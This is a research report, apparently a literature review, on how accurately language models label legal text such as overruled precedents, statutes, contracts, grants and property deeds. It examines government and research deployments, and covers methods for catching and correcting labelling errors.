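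Models also named cases that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. *Garland v. Washington*, from 1914, overruled *Crain v. United States*, but one answer was *Rogers v. Peck*, another case in the text. Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham*, which does not appear in the text and could not have been overruled in 1914 because it dates from 1925. If the cases mentioned in the opinion are the label set, *Rogers* is a plausible but wrong label and *Miles* is an invented one. Longer opinions tend to mention more cases, which gives models more chances to pick a wrong case from the text.

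Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right case in 173 opinions but confirmed the overruling in only 100 when the question named the case. It therefore failed to confirm the overruling in at least 73 opinions where it could find the case. It answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" five times, whereas GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and "false" 55 times. GPT-5 scored higher, but a lawyer might prefer Gemini's errors because "unknown" is a reason to check, while "false" suggests that the precedent still stands.

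The third question is a poor test of reading because the prompt includes the year of each case, so a model can answer from the dates alone. The near-zero scores on the first question are also suspicious, because the Court overruled these cases explicitly. A technical fault in the input or output may have contributed.

The experiment can't show that length caused the errors, because no model received a shortened opinion for comparison. GPT-5 did worse on older cases, naming the right case in 82% of the 154 pairs since 1954 but in only 35% of the 17 pairs before 1882. Older legal language is one possible reason. Another is that models may have memorized famous modern cases in training and depend less on the text.

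### Recall in unfamiliar opinions

In *Beyond the Haystack*, Xia, Srikumar and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on US court opinions published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not answer from memory. The questions were whether the court had affirmed the earlier decision, whether the opinion mentioned a certain person, and whether it contained a certain citation. Half of the citations were fakes with two digits swapped. Without the opinions, the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing.

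When models were given the opinions, accuracy ranged from 65.8% for Llama 3 8B to 86.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guessing scores 50%, so these are kappas of about 0.32 and 0.74. Shuffling the text within small sections lowered every model's accuracy. Surprisingly, shuffling the whole document raised accuracy above that on the intact opinions, to between 80.6% and 96.1%.

*Beyond the Haystack* proposes that models follow the flow of ordinary text and search for isolated facts only when shuffling removes that flow. This explanation is speculative, and the samples contained only 62 to 100 opinions per question. Shuffling is also useless for most legal labels, because a shuffled passage no longer shows whether a court distinguished a case or criticised it.

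Developers often test long inputs by planting a sentence in unrelated text, which resembles the fully shuffled condition. A model chosen for long judgments because it does well on such a test may still make errors on real opinions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error rate also rose 3.1 times as fast with length on intact opinions as on shuffled ones. The position of the fact in the document made no clear difference.

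Current models are probably better at this. In the search experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents running on GPT-6-generation models seldom missed a relevant document once at least half of it had appeared in their input. But choosing relevant documents is easier than labelling every precedent in a judgment, so this result does not give an error rate for labels.

None of these experiments measures how much surrounding text helps when the correct label depends on it. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on search in legal text, existing benchmarks generally don't check that their questions require context. Suppose only 10 of 100 passages need the next paragraph for the right label. Adding that paragraph can then raise accuracy by at most 10 points on account of those passages, and accuracy could fall overall if the extra text causes errors on the other 90. A useful test would label the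 same passages with and without the surrounding text and report results separately for the passages that need it.

### An early test with retrieved law

Models usually get the text of the law through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt. Luo, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Misinformation with Legal Consequences (MisLC)*, using 711 tweets about the war in Ukraine. Models labelled each tweet "misinformation", "factual" or "unsure", and law students supplied the gold labels by applying legal tests for offences such as defamation. All nine models are now out of date, so the results don't show how current models perform.

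Without retrieved legal text, 56.1% of Llama 2 13B's answers contained none of the three allowed words, often because the model declined to answer. Adding extracts from statutes, court decisions and official guidance to the prompt cut that share to 0.1%, but did not make the answers more accurate. F1 for the misinformation label went from 22.0 to 21.7 out of 100, below the 23.1 that labelling every tweet "misinformation" would have scored.

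Adding legal text could also make answers worse. With the same retrieval method, both Llama 3 models answered "unsure" for every tweet. GPT-4o improved from 28.7 to 35.8, but the human experts averaged 71.1.

GPT-4o may not have benefited from the content of the law. With a second retrieval method, it scored 32.3 when given the extracts the software selected and 34.5 when given a random legal document. It also scored 32.3 when given definitions of the exact legal issues in the gold labels. If a random legal document works as well as relevant law, the improvement may come from something else, such as a signal that the task is legal.

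### Definitions and the position of a provision

An extract from a statute can be hard to interpret on its own. For instance, Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of Chapter 41. A model given only a later section of that chapter would have to guess what those terms mean, and their everyday meaning could lead it to a plausible but wrong label. *Transformer-Based Extraction of Statutory Definitions from the U.S. Code* (2025) notes that definitions typically appear in different sections from the terms they govern. The same term can also have several definitions, each for a different part of the law, so attaching the wrong one could mislead the model.

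Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, built Stanford's Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, to supply the missing information. Software first splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units, then combines or divides these into pieces of about 1,000 words. The researchers found that provisions under 100 words often lacked enough context and that those over 2,000 were too complex for a model to process reliably. The software then adds up to four things to each piece:

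- a heading with its citation, its position in the code and the titles of the divisions above it
- definitions of its terms that apply in that part of the code
- the opening words of any sentence that continues across several numbered items
- later text that limits or changes its meaning, such as a proviso

A language model reads each candidate provision with these additions and decides whether it answers the research question. Surani and colleagues used this method to find 514 federal criminal provisions that the most complete earlier survey had missed.

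*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared STARA with two commercial products and an earlier RAG system on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a US state's unemployment insurance law contains a particular rule. The gold labels came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
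| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Earlier RAG system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Of the two commercial products, Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules, while half of the rules Westlaw AI reported were false positives. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other systems, which may have hurt Westlaw AI's score.

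Many of STARA's apparent errors were gaps in the official survey. For example, STARA found five states the survey had missed that have laws or programmes to help unemployed people start a business. Its accuracy was 92% after Afane and colleagues corrected the gold labels. They corrected labels only where STARA disagreed with them, so this figure is not comparable with the other scores in the table.

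It is unclear how much the definitions and headings contributed to STARA's lead, because STARA also reads every provision that passes a broad keyword filter. A standard RAG system reads only the top search results, so it has more chances to miss something. Some of the researchers who built STARA also ran the comparison. Afane and colleagues found that all the systems sometimes confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions, even with the added context.

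### Cross-references and exceptions

A model may have to combine several provisions to label one of them correctly. In Maryland's data breach law, one paragraph lets a company delay telling customers about a breach if notice would impede a criminal investigation. The next requires notice once the police decide it would no longer impede the investigation. A model given only the second paragraph cannot tell which delay that paragraph refers to.

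Singhal and Breaux's results suggest that noticing a cross-reference is much easier than working out how the provisions are related. GPT-4o found every reference in the gold records, although only 58.3% of the references it reported were right. When it had to identify the relationship between provisions, such as whether one is an exception to another, precision was 33.1% and recall was 45.8%. For exemptions, both scores were 37.5%. For definitions, which usually make sense on their own, precision was 100% and recall was about 93%.

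Software can at least follow the references and fetch the text. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system that answers bar exam questions on the Japanese Civil Code. The system finds ten articles whose wording resembles the question, then adds any articles they cite, which typically brings the total to between 11 and 17. The added articles can include a relevant one that shares no wording with the question.

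More legal text in the prompt did not necessarily improve the answers. The most accurate of the three set-ups limited the legal text to 2,400 characters and got 79.3% of 82 questions right. It also required JSON output, so the shorter text may not explain its higher accuracy.

### When the right law is missing or the model misapplies it

Retrieval often misses relevant law. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared 21 ways of dividing and searching German statutes on 525 questions. Searching by subsection or section worked best, and searching fixed-length pieces of text worked worst. Even the best method found, on average, only 47% of the relevant sections in its first ten results. A model that relies on these results may apply a general rule correctly but still get the label wrong because the search missed the section containing an exception.

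Models can also misapply a rule that is in the prompt. According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025), Jurayj and colleagues found that models struggled to apply US federal tax rules when the prompt contained a large collection of them. The models did substantially better when they translated the relevant rules into a formal program that a separate solver then ran. This approach suits tax rules with clear conditions better than a label such as "Criticized", which depends on how a judge describes an earlier case.

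A statute can mislead a model if the court decisions that interpret it are missing. In the blog post *Reasoning Over Recall*, a researcher reports that a model can do worse with the statute alone than with no legal text. A blog post is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible. Suppose a statute treats long leases as sales, and a higher court has since limited that rule to farmland. A model that receives only the statute could label a 30-year lease of a flat as a sale. Without the statute, it might have answered "unclear", which would have prompted a lawyer to look further.

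## What happens when wrong labels reach real legal decisions?

Officials have used model labels to help decide which contracts to cancel, which grants to end and which property records to correct. The worst documented results come from US agencies in 2025, where models had to apply categories that nobody had properly defined. Projects with one clear label and a person checking every flagged item did much better, even with small, outdated models, but their tasks were also easier. It is often hard to tell how much a label influenced the final decision.

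### Contracts marked "munchable"

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, Sahil Lavingia handled part of the review. He was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, and he worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran. On his second day, he finished a first version of a script for labelling contracts. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and published its findings in June 2025.

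The script sent each contract to an older OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to determine whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words.

For the first request, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, the model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes the script gave it an outdated version of the contract. The extraction was unnecessary because a public database already listed the correct values. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

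The second request relied on vague terms. The prompt told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, "soft services", and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It gave examples of some of these but did not define DEI or "core medical/benefits". Its opening lines, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, also exempted health care IT "directly supporting patient care". It was unclear whether a hospital's internet connection met that description. The model flagged several internet contracts, describing one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care".

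Another flagged contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had returned "not found" for every detail in the first request, but it labelled the contract munchable anyway, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". If the label had been "unclear", a reviewer would have known that the model had no information about the contract. The model probably also missed some contracts because it read only the first pages. It flagged very few for DEI, and procurement experts told ProPublica that DEI would rarely appear in the opening pages.

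Nobody can calculate the script's accuracy without gold labels, and two experts could not agree on those without a definition of "munchable". ProPublica found that every clarification added to the prompt because of past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one set of instructions probably followed a complaint from DOGE that the script was not "aggressive enough". Changes like these should reduce omissions but will tend to increase false finds.

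### Did the labels cause the cancellations?

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for blood sample analysis in a VA research project.

That overlap is weak evidence that the list led to the cancellations. The VA said it had 76,000 contracts and had cancelled nearly 600. If it had chosen those 600 at random, about 16 of them would have been among the 2,000 flagged contracts. However, the true overlap could be much larger than two dozen, because the VA had not published a full list of the contracts it cancelled.

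Lavingia said he gave VA employees the whole list, with the contracts labeled "munchable" at the top, and that the VA terminated no contracts "without human review". He added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

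VA employees described a less careful process. Many told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Employees sometimes had little time to justify keeping a contract, and one recalled getting only a few hours. An internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. Both limits predate Lavingia's script, so they do not show how the VA handled his list. But if they still applied, a reviewer would have had little chance to correct a wrong label. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later told ProPublica that because the VA refused to share information, there were no grounds for confidence in its checks.

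### A yes-or-no question about humanities grants

DOGE staffers Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh used an even simpler ChatGPT prompt on grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds museums, libraries and research. According to Fortune (2026), a spreadsheet that the grantees' side presented in court shows that the prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It asked ChatGPT to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation.

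Software can easily read answers in this format, but the prompt did not define DEI, and "relate at all" sets a very low bar. Almost any museum project could be said to serve a diverse public. DOGE cancelled a grant of about $350,000 for heating and air conditioning, which is hard to connect with DEI under any ordinary definition. The prompt also had no "unclear" option, and the explanation came after the label, too late to influence it.

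In March 2026, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and two other groups asked a federal court to rule against the cuts. ACLS published the depositions and other evidence, and says that the ChatGPT answers informed the decisions to end grants. The court later found the cuts unconstitutional. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, Judge McMahon ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters and pointed out how little Fox and Cavanaugh understood about the grants. But her order did not require the government to pay grantees immediately.

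The plaintiffs argued that cancelling a grant because of its connection to DEI violates free speech and equal protection. That argument applies even to correctly labelled grants, so more accurate labels would not have settled the dispute. For the mislabelled grants, the government's own reason for cancelling them was also false.

### Racial covenants in property deeds

In the first half of the 20th century, many US property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but they remain in the records. A 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has about 84 million pages of property records, and one person would need nearly 160 years to read them.

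*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford's RegLab and the county automated the search. Software turned images of the deeds into text, and a model then decided whether each page contained a covenant and, if so, copied the wording. Because the copy often differed slightly from the original, other software found the closest matching passage and highlighted it on the image for a reviewer.

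The team compared five methods on 739 labelled pages. The fine-tuned model was Mistral 7B, trained on about 3,000 other labelled pages.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search that allows misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 99.4% |

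Adding two examples to the prompt sharply reduced the number of covenants GPT-3.5 missed, but it then reported covenants on 23.9% of the pages that had none. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. Fine-tuning avoided the trade-off, and running Mistral on all 5.2 million pages from the relevant decades cost $258.

About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in 1,000 in the full collection. When covenants are that rare, the same false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms for each covenant found. Mistral raised no false alarms on the test pages, but only about 200 of those pages had no covenant, so its true false-alarm rate could still have been 1%. At that rate, a search of 5.2 million pages would have produced around 52,000 false alarms.

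Mistral produced false positives once the team ran it on the full collection. The county's test pages all dated from before the 1940s, but the collection included deeds from the 1970s, some with "fair housing" clauses that *ban* racial discrimination. Mistral labelled some of these clauses as racial covenants. Its training data contained no such clauses, and they share much of their vocabulary with covenants.

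The team removed most of these errors with a confidence score. If $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the tokens "yes" and "no", then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{w_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{w_{\text{yes}}} + e^{w_{\text{no}}}}$$

More than 90% of the false positives from later decades had a confidence below 75%, while all known covenants scored at least 75%. The team kept only pages at or above that threshold, where "yes" is at least three times as probable as "no", and dropped any clause containing the words "fair housing". It then checked a random sample of 200 remaining finds. Two were wrong, which puts precision between 96.4% and 99.7%.

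Recall on the full collection is less certain. The team chose many of its labelled pages by searching for words such as "Mongolian", so covenants with unusual wording were probably scarce in the test. In an earlier pilot, two county employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants, or one per 220 pages. The model found about 7,500 deeds with covenants, or one per 690 pages. The pilot may have covered years when covenants were common, so the gap does not prove that the model missed many. Reading a random sample of unflagged pages from each decade would give a better estimate of recall.

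The errors also do limited harm. County lawyers must approve every redaction, and had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants by the time of the paper. If the model flags a clause wrongly, they lose a few minutes. If it misses a covenant, an offensive clause stays in the records but has no legal force. The county also keeps an unredacted copy, so it can reverse a mistaken redaction.

### Police officers in wrongful-conviction files

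Innocence Project New Orleans holds thousands of pages of police reports and trial transcripts from wrongful convictions. Its researchers want to know which officers worked on each case and in what role, partly to compare cases involving the same officer. In *Improving LLM-driven information extraction*, Ibrahim and Passmore (2024) had models list each officer's name, the context of each mention and the officer's role, such as "Lead Detective" or "Crime Lab Analyst".

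According to results from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 93% of the officers when it received one page at a time, but only 48% when it received the whole document. Precision was higher with the whole document, at 82% compared with 49%. Newer models handle long documents better, so the gap is probably smaller now.

A precision of 49% would be alarming if the extracted names went straight into a database of police misconduct. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku found 212 of 232 officers across 19 documents, but it also returned 655 other names. The context and role fields make many of these names easy to remove. For example, a model listed Thomas Burns, the father of a victim, but gave his role as "Not a law enforcement officer". Some of the others counted as false may belong to real officers, because the gold labels came from search patterns that could have missed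 them.

The scores cover only names, so they do not show how often the roles were right. A wrong role could do more damage than an extra name. If a model labels an officer who only guarded the scene as the lead detective, a researcher may blame that officer for someone else's investigation, because both the name and the role will look plausible.

### Names on a sanctions database

OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* describes a similar risk. OpenSanctions runs a database of sanctioned people and companies that investigators use to screen customers. Much of its information comes from official lists, but regulators often announce penalties in press releases, so OpenSanctions uses a language model to extract the names and details.

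Its examples of errors include several of the types in this report:

- The model drops "junior" from a name, which could make a son indistinguishable from his father.
- It misses an alias that follows "doing business as", so a search for that trading name would find nothing.
- It creates an entry for "An unnamed individual", although the prompt tells it to leave such people out.
- It invents a date of birth, a place of birth and a family relationship that the source never mentions.

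An invented date of birth is especially dangerous because investigators use dates of birth to tell people with the same name apart. A wrong one could clear the sanctioned person or implicate somebody else.

OpenSanctions says that most extractions are entirely or mostly correct, but gives no error rate. The number of corrections needed ranges from a handful in some datasets to hundreds in others. Analysts therefore check every model extraction against the original text, and edit it if necessary, before it enters the database.

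### What separated the better uses from the worse ones

| Use | Definition of the label | Text supplied | Testing beforehand | Chance to contest a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | Examples, but key terms undefined | First 10,000 characters | None known | VA staff reviewed the list, but many could not see who decided |
| NEH grants | None for DEI | Apparently a description of each grant | None known | Grantees sued after losing their money |
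| Racial covenants | A clause that restricts property by race | Every page, one at a time | 739 pages, then 200 finds from the full search | County lawyers can reject any redaction |
| Police officers | A list of ranks and job titles | Every page, one at a time | 19 documents, names only | Researchers can filter names by context and role |
| OpenSanctions | Fixed fields for names and details | The notice or press release | No published error rate | Analysts can correct an entry before accepting it |

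Model strength does not explain the difference. Mistral 7B was small even in 2024, and a stronger model at the VA would still have had to guess what "munchable" meant from the first few pages.

The difficulty of the question explains part of the difference. The text of a deed shows whether it contains a racial restriction. Whether the VA could maintain its own ceiling lifts depends on its staff and budget, which a contract does not describe. Sending the model the full contract would have fixed its error about what the lifts were for, but the model still could not have determined whether the VA could maintain them.

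The projects also differ in what happens if a reviewer does nothing. In Santa Clara, a deed stays as it is until a lawyer approves the change, so a hurried reviewer leaves a covenant in place for longer. VA employees had to argue for keeping a contract once it was on a termination list, at least in the reviews before Lavingia's script, so rushing could let a needed contract end. Neither system reliably catches what the model misses, because reviewers mainly see what it has flagged.

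### How the EU AI Act treats legal labelling

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, a label that depends largely on a system's intended use. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* lists the areas in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement and the administration of justice. The justice category covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It does not cover a company that labels its own contracts. It most likely does not cover an agency that cancels a supplier's contract either, so a European version of the VA script would probably not count as high-risk under this category.

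Under Article 6(3), even a court's system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four alternative conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Another firm, Freshfields, gives turning unstructured text into structured data and classifying documents as examples of narrow procedural tasks, and legal annotation seems to fit that description.

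According to Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, call for a narrow reading of the exception because the high-risk rules protect fundamental rights. The exception does not cover profiling, and a labelling tool also loses it if the tool is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

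The Act could therefore treat the same labelling task differently depending on how it is used. Software that sorts a court's incoming files into judgments, contracts and statutes probably qualifies for the exception. Software that labels *Tarrow v. Bell* "Overruled" for a judge about to decide a tenant's claim probably does not, because the label could determine which law the judge applies. Extracting breath test results from Slovak judgments for academic research is outside the justice category, but the system would fall within it if a court used the same results to suggest the length of a driving ban. These are only likely readings, since the European Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

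The high-risk rules for these systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in the Annex III areas. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards that would help companies show compliance were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

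## How can the remaining errors be caught or corrected?

When a model assigns a wrong label from the list of allowed labels, another model or a person has to reread the passage to catch the error, and both miss many errors. Researchers who only need totals can instead measure the model's error rates on a hand-labelled sample and use them to correct the totals, without finding the individual mistakes.

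| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the label set | Invented labels and many format failures | Wrong labels that are on the list |
| Search the source for the quoted evidence | Made-up or altered quotations | Real quotations that support a different label |
| Run the same model again | Answers that vary by chance | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Ask a second model | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both make |
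| Use the model's confidence | Wrong labels given with low confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Let the model abstain | Passages that no label fits | Passages where the model picks a label anyway |
| Have an expert review the label | Any wrong label, in principle | Some plausible mistakes, and omissions if the expert sees only what the model reported |

Omissions are especially hard to catch because they leave no label or quotation to check, so a person or another model has to search the document again.

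### Checking labels and quotations against a source

Checking that each answer is in the label set is easy, but constrained decoding makes it largely unnecessary. Lawyers can check citations in a similar way. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that looks up citations among more than 18 million in a public database. The service flags cases it cannot find, but it does not check whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for.

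Searching the text for the model's quotations has the same limit. A model that wrongly labels the *Tarrow* sentence "Criticized" can quote "We decline to extend *Tarrow* to leases" as evidence, and the quotation passes the check because it appears in the text.

The search also has to accept quotations that have been legitimately shortened. While building *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, the researchers noticed that their model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied. A plain text search would reject these valid quotations as made up, so their software looks for each fragment separately. But a quotation could then pass even if the model left out an exception between two real fragments.

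A model can make fewer serious errors if it quotes the source before giving a verdict. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) tested a system that checks spoken claims against legal sources. When the model gave its verdict directly, it made 13 serious errors on 141 claims. When it restated the claim and quoted the relevant sentence before comparing them, it made five. Most of the original 13 errors involved true claims with words such as "can't" or "only". Accuracy was the same with both methods because the more careful prompt also led the model to answer "not covered" more often.

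Detection rates depend heavily on the type of error. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from US appellate briefs. GPT-5, which could search legal databases, found 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the misstated holdings and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its overall recall was 84.4% and its F1 was 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its alarms were false. About a quarter of the citations in this test contained an error. The share is probably lower in ordinary filings, where an even larger proportion of alarms would then be false.

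Stricter instructions can help models catch more errors. When Verma told models to check that the cited page itself supports the claim, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong page numbers in court opinions, but they also rejected more valid citations.

### Repeated runs and second opinions

In the Slovak judgments, a model often repeated the same wrong label. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how little repeated runs add. Seven open models judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs among items with the same gold label, then $N$ runs contain as much information as

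$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.8, ten runs are worth 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Further runs would barely help, because the value can never exceed $1/\rho$. The questions were not legal and the models were fairly small, but the Slovak results suggest that newer models have the same problem.

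Changing the prompt between runs may reveal more errors. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used a small model's labels to train RoBERTa on party manifestos. RoBERTa reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 83.6% when trained on gold labels. Lu and Smith then put different examples in the small model's prompt for each run and substituted gold labels wherever its answer changed, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy to 81.6%. Substituting gold labels where the small model was least certain gave 71.1%. The first method may have replaced more labels, though, which would give it an advantage.

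The best evidence from legal text on using a second model comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). Each model read a passage from a US court opinion that cited another case, then chose the cited case's holding from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" became the right answer.

On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages. Accepting its answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed cut this to 9.4%. The share of right answers barely changed, but the share of passages sent to a person even though a right option was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

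Suppose a wrong holding costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary review. The second model is worth using if

$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0$$

which is true whenever $k$ is above about 1.1. A wrong holding in a court filing surely costs more than that. The right value of $k$ also depends on the label, for the same reason that some errors deserve a higher severity score. But half of the wrong holdings survived, because both models had chosen the same one.

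A second model is less reliable at choosing the right label than at detecting a possible error. For *GANDR* (2026), two law-trained annotators labelled 148 legal claims that a model had audited. The model and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support, but they chose the same verdict, out of four options, in only 45.8% of cases. A disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to send a passage to a lawyer, but not to adopt the second model's label.

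### Confidence and abstention

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which labels are doubtful, though asking for it is the simplest check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports high-confidence error rates of up to 31.7% on Indian law, with particular trouble over recent changes to statutes. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), which had models select studies for literature reviews, the models that found nearly all the relevant studies often had the least reliable confidence scores. If the same is true of contracts, confidence scores will be least useful for the high-recall models that due diligence needs.

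Probabilities taken directly from the model are more useful. Demir also tested four models that return a probability for every option, including a newer version of Jev. When one passage had a right option and another didn't, the models gave "none of these" a higher probability for the passage without one 73% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A legal team can set a threshold for this probability and send passages above it to a person.

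Simply offering models an option to abstain works less well. When no holding was right, the six text-generating models still picked one in 38% to 86% of passages. Jev did so in 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the passages that had a right answer. Most of the models were small and cheap and ran with little reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

### Do reviewers catch plausible errors?

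People are good at spotting errors they can see on the page but much worse at spotting those that depend on a rule. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the written rules for which figures count. These rule-based errors most closely resemble a label that is plausible but wrong, because the figure is in the table and looks reasonable.

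Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, when they had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected.

Experts may be less likely to defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of over-reliance when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found strong over-reliance used crowdworkers who knew little about the task and had little stake in the result.

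*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports fairly encouraging results from an experiment in which 66 law students reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles where the defendant had not responded. The students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. Some saw recommendations from GPT-4.1 with supporting quotations, and the software discarded any quotation it could not find in the case file.

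Students with recommendations were 25.9% faster, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. Five of the requirements had any defects to find, and the published precision and recall imply these approximate totals for them:

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Requirements wrongly rejected | 128 | 70 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. The students caught most of the model's mistakes, but they accepted some that students working alone had avoided. Recommendations did not help them find gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, a task that took more reasoning than looking up a date. Both groups found three of the six defects.

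The students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four. This time pressure may cause staff to miss defects. Worledge and colleagues found that six of 92 sampled requests for judgment had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had granted all six.

### Correcting the count of a rare clause

False alarms on a rare label lower precision, as in contract review, and inflate any count of the label. Suppose 2% of 10,000 contracts contain a certain clause, and the labeller has 95% *sensitivity* (another name for recall) and 95% *specificity* (the share of contracts without the clause that it correctly leaves unflagged).

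| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains the clause | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Does not contain it | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged contracts, or 28%, contain the clause. A researcher who reported the flagged share would estimate that 6.8% of contracts contain the clause, when the true share is 2%.

The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model labels, recovers the true share. The flagged share $p$ combines correct flags and false alarms. If $\pi$ is the true share, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

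$$p = Se \times \pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.068 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.018}{0.90} = 0.02$$

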